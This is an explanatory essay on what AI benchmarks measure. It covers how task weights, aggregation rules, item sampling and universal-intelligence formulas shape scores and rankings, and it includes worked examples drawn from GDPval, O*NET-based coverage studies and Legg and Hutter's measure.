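# What an AI benchmark measures: task distributions, sampled items and abilities

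## The parts of an evaluation: tasks, items, weights and scores

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring how well an AI system performs. An evaluator gives the system some work, such as exam questions, broken software to repair or games to play, and scores the results. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard collections of problems with a common scoring rule, so that developers can compare their systems on the same work. The outcome is usually a single number, which buyers use to choose between systems and researchers use to track progress. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these numbers too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks in several of its key provisions.

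A benchmark score depends on the system and on choices people made before running it: which problems count, how much weight each one gets, and which ones the system is given. Other choices would have given the same system a different score and sometimes a different rank.

A task is a type of problem with specified inputs, permitted outputs or actions, and a scoring rule. An item is one instance of a task. For example, if the task is adding two three-digit numbers, 417 + 386 is an item.

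### The weighted average

The notation in this field owes much to José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València. He presented it in a summer-school lecture in A Coruña (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) and wrote it up in *AI Evaluation* (2016), a paper largely superseded by his journal article *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017).

An evaluation starts from the task space, M, which is the set of everything the evaluator wants to cover. Any one member of M is written μ (mu). Members can be broad task types or single items, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The system under test is π (pi). When π attempts μ, the scoring rule yields a result, R(π, μ), which can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a firm that tests language models, describes a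 stricter rule for an office-automation test. A system earns the share of objectives it completed, but earns zero if it broke any of the task's guardrails. A system that completes nine of ten objectives therefore scores 0.9 if it broke no guardrails and 0 if it broke any.

Many systems behave partly at random, and graders make mistakes, so two attempts at the same item can give two results. The formula therefore uses the expected result, E[R(π, μ)], the average over many attempts. Last come the weights. Each μ has a weight p(μ), never negative, and the weights sum to one. Together they form the task distribution, p. The aggregate score, Φ (phi), multiplies each expected result by its weight and adds up the products:

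Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], with the sum running over every μ in M.

We can read p as either how much each task matters to somebody or the probability that a given task turns up. If p is a probability, Φ is the system's expected result on the next task that arrives.

The sum is older than the lecture and came out of attempts to define intelligence mathematically. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped devise the C-test, in which a program generates letter series (a, d, g, j, ... with m as the answer) and the score adds up results across levels of difficulty. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later let M contain every computable environment an agent might face, with weights that halve with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program describing the environment. Hernández-Orallo pointed out that the same sum, with only M, p and R changed, fits ordinary practice such as testing a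 classifier on a handful of public datasets.

In practice, however, the weight of a single item can be hard to see. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. Two of them, HLE-Diamond with 1,000 questions and the science test CritPt with 40 problems, each carry 10 per cent of the total. One HLE-Diamond question is therefore worth 0.01 points on the 100-point index, and one CritPt problem is worth 0.25, or 25 times as much. Another evaluation, with 3,000 knowledge questions, carries 15 per cent of the total but would carry 58 per cent if every item in the index counted equally.

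### Worst cases and best cases

An average allows strength in one place to make up for weakness in another. Where that is unacceptable, the evaluator can take the lowest expected result instead:

Φmin(π, M) = the minimum of E[R(π, μ)] over all μ in M.

Worst-case scoring, which takes the minimum result, suits work in which one weak spot is enough to do harm, and good results on easy problems do not raise the score. Taking the maximum instead gives the best-case score, Φmax. Researchers rarely say they are running a best-case evaluation, but Hernández-Orallo observes that they can produce one by choosing which problems to test their own method on. Machine-learning researchers used to routinely do something close to this, testing on ten or twenty datasets they had picked from a large public repository.

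A system's average, worst-case and best-case scores can differ widely. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the four category scores behind the Intelligence Index for the language model Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The categories have equal weight, so the average is 26, while the worst case is 13.0 and the best case is 40.6.

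Those extremes depend on how finely the evaluator divides the task space. The minimum over four categories is 13.0. Over thousands of individual questions it would be zero for this model, and very probably for every other, because a single question that a system never gets right brings the minimum to zero. The average, by contrast, stays the same when the evaluator splits a category into its items and divides the category's weight among them.

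### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Suppose an evaluation covers translation, arithmetic and planning. System A scores 0.9 on translation, 0.5 on arithmetic and 0.2 on planning. System B scores 0.6 on each. An evaluator who cares mostly about translation might set the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. System A then gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71 and beats B, which gets 0.60. Another evaluator, with more planning to do, might set the weights at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the same task scores, A then gets 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.43 and loses to B, which still gets 0.60.

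| Aggregation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Average, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Best case | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Any weighted average of A's results lies between its worst and its best, so an evaluator who can choose p freely can report anything from 0.2 to 0.9 for A, but only 0.6 for B. With the weight on arithmetic held at 0.3, B takes the lead when the weight on planning passes about 0.26. At that point both systems score 0.60, and the aggregate doesn't show that B scores the same on every kind of task while A fails most planning items. In *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), Hernández-Orallo warns that evaluators lose this information when they summarise many results in one number.

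Subtracting one aggregate from the other shows when a reversal is possible:

Φ(A) − Φ(B) = Σ p(μ) · (E[R(A, μ)] − E[R(B, μ)]).

If A scores higher than B on every task, each term in the sum is zero or positive, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. Changing the weights can reverse their ranking only if each system scores higher than the other on at least one task.

Real systems often change order when the weights change. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled items from 54 benchmarks, labelled them by subject and ran fifteen language models on a selection. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5 per cent) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. That comparison moves all the weight from one subject to another, and much smaller changes can have very little effect. *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building interactive data dashboards, reweighted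 its 120 tasks so that each topic counted equally. Only two models swapped places, and their scores had overlapped statistically before the reweighting. Leaving out one topic at a time changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models.

The ranking in *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use software tools on financial work, is even more stable. Each model's score is an average of nine metrics, so the weights are part of R, but the arithmetic is the same. Dropping any one metric barely changed the ranking. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two orders are identical, never fell below 0.974. The ranking in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models shift their register in response to prompts, falls in between. The same four models ranked highest under every weighting tried, but the paper reports that the order of the first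 three was an artefact of the weights.

Changing the weights seldom reorders a leaderboard drastically, but it matters among close competitors, where someone choosing a system most needs the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* examined pairs of models whose overall scores were within five percentage points of each other. The median overall gap was 1.24 points, but within individual subjects the typical pair differed by 4.70 points on average. All these checks only redistribute weight among tasks that the benchmark already contains, so a task that nobody included has zero weight in every one of them.

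### Putting results on comparable scales

Averaging makes sense only if a point means roughly the same thing on every task. Suppose a benchmark gives a weight of one half each to a quiz scored from 0 to 1 and an arcade game scored from 0 to 10,000. System C gets a perfect 1 on the quiz and 4,000 in the game, while System D gets 0 on the quiz and 4,100 in the game. The aggregates are 2,000.5 for C and 2,050 for D, so D ranks higher despite failing the quiz, which can change the total by at most half a point. Dividing the game scores by 10,000 before averaging gives C 0.70 and D 0.205.

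Hernández-Orallo considers unequal scales acceptable in some cases. If both results are in euros, the task with more money at stake should dominate. Otherwise someone has to normalise the results, which also requires judgement.

The judgement is easiest to see when a scale has no maximum, as with Elo ratings, which rank competitors by the outcomes of pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses an Elo rating for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15 per cent of its index. To include the rating in an average, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 0.05, which adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight, which the published percentages don't show.

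### Task, dataset and sampling procedure

People often use a benchmark's name for three different things: the task, the dataset that represents it, and the procedure that picks the items a system is tested on. Carro and colleagues distinguish the task from the test dataset in their framework, and Hernández-Orallo insists on separating the definition of a benchmark from the way an evaluator administers it.

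Addition shows why. The task of adding two three-digit numbers covers 810,000 ordered pairs, from 100 + 100 to 999 + 999. A dataset for it might be a file of 5,000 sums. An evaluator short of time might run 200 of those. If the author of the file happened to avoid sums that need carrying, a system can get every line right and still be bad at addition. If the file is fine but runs from easy to hard, and the evaluator takes the first 200 lines, the result is misleading for a different reason. A better dataset would cure the missing carries. The sorted file only needs a better way of picking lines. (A generator, a program that produces fresh items, can take the place of the file.)

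An evaluator who can run only n items could choose the n with the most weight. This covers as much of p as possible, but the choice is predictable, and developers will tune their systems to those items. The evaluator could instead draw items at random with probabilities equal to p, so that the plain average of the results estimates Φ. Hernández-Orallo argues that evaluators can usually do better by spreading the sample over dissimilar items, or over the range of difficulty where results are still uncertain, and then correcting for the way they chose the items.

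Suppose M consists of 110 exercises of one kind and 20 of another, all with equal weight, and the evaluator samples ten of each. The system solves eight from the large group and two from the small one. The plain average is 0.50, but it counts the two groups equally, so it reflects the sampling procedure rather than the task distribution. Weighting each group by its size gives (110 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 130, or about 0.71, which is the proper estimate of Φ.

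*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 items from one pool in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the subject proportions of each of two well-known benchmarks. A model's accuracy varied between these sampling methods by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean.

### What M and p have to represent

Hernández-Orallo's guideline is that the task space and task distribution must together represent a definite task or ability, because the pair determines what an evaluation measures. An ability is a property of a system that helps it perform well across a range of tasks.

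When the target is a task, the evaluator can compare the items and weights with the actual work. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* did this for an imagined legal chatbot, selecting English items that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B came first on a general mix balanced by subject, but Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the same family, ranked above it on the legal mix. Both rankings can be correct because the two mixes measure different things.

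Benchmarks that share a name can differ in M and p. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and more than half of its English questions are about the humanities and social sciences. In its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, 76.1 per cent of the questions come from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean exam may be weaker in Korean or weaker in engineering, and we can't tell which from the two total scores alone.

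## Where the weights on tasks come from

MMLU and KMMLU contain different questions, so they have different task distributions. In most benchmarks, each collected item counts once, so a task's weight depends on how many items of that kind were collected. An evaluator can also weight tasks by how often they come up, by how much money they are worth, or by a formal rule that covers every task a computer could present, and a high score supports a different claim under each weighting.

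### Equal weight on whatever was collected

If each of n items has a weight of 1/n, the aggregate is the share of the collection that a system gets right. That share doesn't automatically generalize beyond the collection, because most collections are convenience samples, made up of whatever items were easiest to get.

Pooling many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, as a comparison with real jobs shows. The usual reference for jobs in the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database of occupations and what people do in them. *Working with AI* (2025) reports that O*NET divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 job-specific tasks, then groups those tasks into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 332 intermediate ones, then 41 general ones, such as "assisting and caring for others".

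*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general activities. As of June 2026, the benchmarks covered 24 of them. The other 17, which are physical and managerial, had no public benchmark. Coverage of the 24 was very uneven, with one benchmark for controlling machines and processes and 21 for assisting and caring for others. Nine of those 21 are versions of MMLU and five are versions of MMMU, an exam that includes images, so an equal average of all 21 would put two-thirds of the weight for "caring" on two families of exam questions.

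### Frequency

Suppose a bookkeeper processes 2,000 invoices a year at six minutes each, writes 12 monthly reports at ten hours each, and prepares one set of annual accounts in 80 hours. The work takes 400 hours in total. An AI system gets 95 per cent of the invoices right, 60 per cent of the reports and 10 per cent of the annual accounts.

| Weighting | Invoices | Reports | Annual accounts | Aggregate score |
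|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.55 |
| By frequency | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.95 |
| By hours worked | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.675 |

The frequency-weighted score is the chance that the system does the next job well. That is useful for a help desk, where requests matter about equally. It is a poor guide for the bookkeeper's employer, because the system could fail the annual accounts every time and its score would barely drop.

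O*NET has data for weights of this kind. It rates how often workers do each task on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Working with AI* combines these ratings with employment figures to roughly estimate how often the US workforce performs each of the 332 intermediate activities. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used the ratings as a filter instead. Starting from 18,796 task statements in 923 occupations, it kept tasks that a worker could finish on a computer and that came up more than once a month. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Of the bookkeeper's three tasks, this filter would keep only the invoices.

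Evaluators can also count what people ask AI systems to do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory, who matched anonymised conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, and traffic from software that calls it, to O*NET tasks. Weights from such logs suit a company that wants to know how well it serves its current users. But people stop asking for things that a system does badly, so those tasks get less weight. If a model is very bad at preparing annual accounts, people will rarely ask it to do so, and its failures will barely lower its usage-weighted score.

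### Economic value: GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do work that people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that adoption and economic growth are lagging indicators, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing models directly on paid work could give an earlier signal.

GDPval started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, it ranked occupations by total wages, roughly the number of workers times their average pay, and took the top five whose work was mostly digital. This produced 44 occupations, one short of the full 45, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

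To decide whether an occupation was "mostly digital", the researchers built a small task distribution from its O*NET tasks. They used the language model GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. They then divided each task's ratings for frequency, importance and relevance by the maximum possible rating, and used the average as the task's weight. A task rated 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance would get (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.73. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its total weight.

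Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. For those 220, other professionals compare a model's product with the professional's without being told which is which. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

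So money determines which occupations enter the task space, but has no further effect on the weights. Every occupation gets 1/44 of the total, whatever its wage bill. Within the published set, every task counts for 1/220, although Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for each by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage. The least valuable task was worth $12.59 and the most valuable $4,114.20, about 327 times as much. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Weighting tasks by dollar value would have given longer tasks more weight, so it would probably have lowered the scores.

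A win rate also counts all losses equally, even when they differ greatly in financial cost. When graders re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of its outputs as catastrophic if used in real life, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. They most often judged its output acceptable but weaker than the human one.

Much paid work is missing from GDPval. The selection rules exclude smaller sectors and occupations that are mostly manual. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The remaining tasks come with full instructions and allow a single attempt, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to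 find the data. The abstract of the conference version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents as "knowledge-work tasks", which is a fairer label than the original "real-world economically valuable tasks".

The best result in the 2025 paper was 47.6 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models had improved from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 39.0 per cent for GPT-5. All of these models are now several generations old, so the near-parity with professionals that made news in 2025 does not describe current models. GDPval is still in use. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* lists only two benchmarks under developing objectives and strategies, a variant of GDPval and the bar exam for lawyers. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for its current generation of models, opens with results from five other tests.

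Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against choosing domains by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the strongest models. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that for many tasks a top model is already not worth its price.

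The argument for GDPx's weights is reasonable if the aim is to see what the most expensive models are good for. However, those weights depend on a forecast of where the money will be, whereas GDPval's selection depends on wages that employers have already paid. The choice of domains also matters a great deal. In 2025 the strongest models were approaching parity with professionals on GDPval's government tasks, and GDPx has no government tasks. When GDPx came out in November 2026, the best model scored 12 per cent. The drop from 47.6 per cent on GDPval doesn't show a decline in AI, since the tasks, the scoring and the models are all different.

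### How much of real work the benchmarks cover

Researchers can check a benchmark's economic or occupational claim by counting how much of O*NET it covers, but the result depends heavily on which level they count. GDPval's published tasks involve 26 of the 41 general work activities (63.4 per cent) but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14.15 per cent). A general activity counts as covered if a single task involves it, so coverage of broad categories rises quickly. The full database has 18,796 tasks, so the 1,470 are presumably those of the selected occupations.

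*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses the 332 intermediate activities to measure its benchmark's coverage of individual occupations. The benchmark has 114 items for economists, on which AI scores 0.88, but they cover two of the ten activities relevant to the job. For purchasing coordinators, 117 items cover one of ten activities. A hundred more items of the same kind would make the score more precise but leave the other nine activities untested.

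*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports much higher coverage, at 71.9 per cent of the daily tasks involved. Its designers built tasks around skills that many computer-using occupations share. They count a job requirement as covered when their tasks represent it, and they weight occupations by employment when calculating each skill's coverage, so one versatile task can cover a large part of the workforce.

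| Source | What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, 452 benchmarks | General work activities | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 220 tasks | General work activities | 26 of 41 (63.4%) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 220 tasks | Specific tasks | 208 of 1,470 (14.15%) |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, economists | Intermediate activities relevant to the job | 2 of 10 |
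| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Daily tasks, through shared skills | 71.9% |

The percentages in the table can't be ranked against one another. Coverage of specific tasks is the most demanding measure, and GDPval, though designed around O*NET from the start, covers only about one in seven. A claim that a model can do "most of an accountant's job" requires coverage of specific tasks and weights for the tasks covered.

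### Every computable environment

Surveys of jobs cover human workers in one country and period. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, including animals and machines unlike any yet built. They surveyed informal definitions of intelligence, summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula.

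An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a game of chess or a stream of numbers to predict. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible: any positive weight, repeated infinitely often, adds up to infinity. They weight each environment by its simplicity instead:

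Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every computable environment μ.

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ is the aggregate score Φ with M set to all computable environments and p(μ) set to 2^(−K(μ)). The weights sum to at most one, and rescaling them to sum to exactly one would not change any ranking.

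Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, because a random string of bits is half as likely to match a program that is one bit longer. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

The justification is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for expecting simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making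 across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula ranks some familiar systems in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

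But the same halving puts nearly all the weight on very simple environments. An environment of complexity 10 has as much weight as 2^100 (about 1.27 × 10^30) environments of complexity 110. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore includes a "wide range of environments", but only quite a narrow range has much effect on the score. An agent that excelled at long, intricate problems but was careless with trivial ones would score badly.

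### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. If the machine has built-in commands for handling lists, environments made of lists have shorter programs and get more weight.

Theorists usually treat the choice of machine as minor. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. A ten-bit difference is negligible in the complexity of a billion-bit file, but it changes a task's weight by a factor of 1,024.

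Suppose agent A earns the full reward of 1 in environment X and nothing in Y, while agent B does the reverse. On a machine where X takes 5 bits to describe and Y takes 15, A scores 1,024 times as high as B. If another machine swaps those lengths, B leads by the same factor. Both machines are universal, and the definition doesn't favour either.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ for a given reference machine. One possible environment never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI chooses, and gives full reward forever after any other first action. This environment is computable, so some choice of universal weights gives it 99.9 per cent of the total and spreads the remaining 0.1 per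 cent over everything else. Under those weights, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, we can also choose universal weights that bring its score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems shows why no other formula could avoid the problem. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each does better than the other in some environment. Over all computable environments, this is true of any two agents that don't perform identically everywhere, since Leike and Hutter show how to build an environment that rewards one agent's behaviour and punishes the other's. Every ranking of agents over the full set of environments therefore depends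 on the weights.

These constructions are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. A definition based on how easily a machine can be translated to and from a standard machine still requires someone to choose the standard. Another attempt was to find a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, but none exists.

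Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. That may well be true, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

### An approximation that runs

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs, run each one as an environment for the agent, and average the rewards the agent earns. The probability of generating a particular program halves with each extra bit of length, so the sampling already applies the weights and a plain average is enough. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

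Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random output. They discard any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in a cycle of interaction, because some programs never finish. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed in sign, which gives an agent acting at random an expected score of zero.

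They tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest agent. With 100,000 cycles of interaction per program, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, from the random agent in last place to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, in first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The order of the other agents stayed the same.

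The sample also shows how much weight falls on trivial environments. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs of under five symbols did not make interesting environments, while they could not understand many of those with 30 symbols. To save computing time, they switched to a sampler that concentrates on the programs where results vary most, which halved the share of short programs to 20 per cent. They corrected for this change when averaging, so the short programs kept their full weight in the final score.

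Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which the agent receives rewards and observations, made no qualitative difference. This is mildly reassuring about the reference-machine problem. But these are all small variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have a single data point.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics have argued that a general ranking of agents is impossible in principle. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in the 1990s. In a search problem, an algorithm looks through a finite set of places one by one to find one with a good value. If every possible assignment of values to places is equally likely, and no algorithm looks in the same place twice, then all algorithms perform equally well on average.

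If three boxes may each hold a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. When these are equally likely, any search rule finds its first prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, the second box in two, and the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. No rule can do better, because opening one box reveals nothing about the others.

Equal weight on every possible problem is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for arbitrary distributions. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, call it block uniformity, which means that any two problems containing the same values in a different order must be equally likely. Suppose exactly one of the three boxes holds a prize, and each box is equally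 likely to hold it. Five of the eight arrangements now have zero weight, so the distribution is not uniform, yet every search rule still needs two openings on average to find the prize.

The rules no longer tie if the prize is in box C half the time, and in A or B a quarter of the time each. Opening C first then takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 openings on average, while leaving C until last takes 2.25. Opening C first is better because it fits the distribution.

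Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible fraction of all possible classes of problems have the symmetry that the no-free-lunch result requires, and that the classes people care about in practice are unlikely to be among them. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, for functions on the real numbers, the result holds only in a few extreme cases. The result also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because its weights favour simple environments over complex ones.

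Weighting by simplicity may not separate algorithms by much, however. Everitt and colleagues proved that weighting search problems this way gives some algorithms an advantage over others, but also that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm can do much better than random search on average. These results are about search problems rather than Legg and Hutter's environments, so they don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a universal average can make real differences look small.

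Comparing systems on a benchmark can still be meaningful under these theorems. A benchmark has a particular task distribution, and if that distribution isn't block uniform, systems can differ on it for good reason. The theorems do rule out the claim that one system is better than another without reference to a distribution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that knowing the real world is not uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm. One also has to argue that the algorithm suits the problems the world presents. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), too, the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's built-in preferences match them.

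In one of Wolpert's examples, a scientist compares several learning methods on held-out data and picks the one that did best, while a second scientist picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two chosen methods do equally well on cases that were not in the data. Nobody would follow the second scientist. Wolpert thinks this is because everyone already assumes something about which problems occur, although nobody has managed to write the assumption down.

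### A universal distribution or one with a purpose

A universal distribution does not depend on any culture or species, and it won't go out of date when the job market changes. It also protects against a weakness of tests designed for people. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine could earn a respectable IQ with a set of specialized programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else. Such a machine would fail in most of the environments that Υ sums over. These are good reasons to use a universal distribution when asking what intelligence is or proving theorems about ideal agents.

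Weights based on program length are not enough for somebody deciding whether to use a system. A high Υ supports the claim that an agent would do well in an environment drawn at random from short programs on a chosen machine, but no employer or regulator deals with environments drawn that way. Wolpert shows that a search algorithm performs well when a list describing the algorithm matches a list giving the probability of each problem it will meet. By that reasoning, the weights should come from the setting where the system will be used.

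Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its general capabilities index. A research group with similar work could learn more from that result than from a model's place on the index. A hospital could learn very little from either and would have to collect its own tasks, which is expensive and has to be repeated as the work changes.

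Legg and Veness suggest that if a more complicated reference machine were used, the best choice would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge was as likely to come up in the test as in reality. Such a machine would still be universal in the mathematical sense, but whoever built it would first have to find out which tasks occur in the real world and how often.

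## What a fixed set of items can say about tasks not in it

An evaluator who has chosen the right weights for a set of tasks can still rarely run every task. Suppose a hospital receives 50,000 questions a year from patients and tests a system on 300 of them. The score measures performance on those 300, but the hospital also wants to know how the system would do on the other 49,700 and on next year's questions. How well the score predicts that depends on which of these larger collections the hospital is asking about and how it picked the 300.

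### Two populations and two standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value it estimates. An evaluator may want to estimate either the system's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, which form a finite population, or its expected score on all questions of that kind, a far larger and mostly hypothetical population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

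Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite population that nobody has seen. A score then varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder for the system than others, which produces between-item variance. The system may also get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, which produces within-item variance. With n items and K runs of each:

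Standard error for all such questions = √(between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × K))

Standard error for these items only = √(within-item variance / (n × K))

The formula for the fixed set has no between-item term because the evaluator runs every item in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no random variation.

Suppose the between-item variance is 0.15, the within-item variance is 0.10, and the evaluator can afford 200 runs.

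| Design | Standard error, these items only | Standard error, all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 10 runs each | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| 200 items, 1 run each | 0.022 | 0.035 |

Both designs require the same amount of testing and measure performance on their own items equally well, but the 20-item design's estimate is two and a half times as uncertain for questions outside the set. Running those 20 items a million times each would only reduce its standard error to 0.087, because repeats add no information about other questions.

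Most evaluators who report a standard error divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of n. For the 200 items above, this gives 0.035, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. With one run per item, the evaluator can't calculate the smaller figure, because a single answer doesn't show whether the system would get the same result again. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer may therefore be right that their model is better on this test without having shown that it is better at this kind of question.

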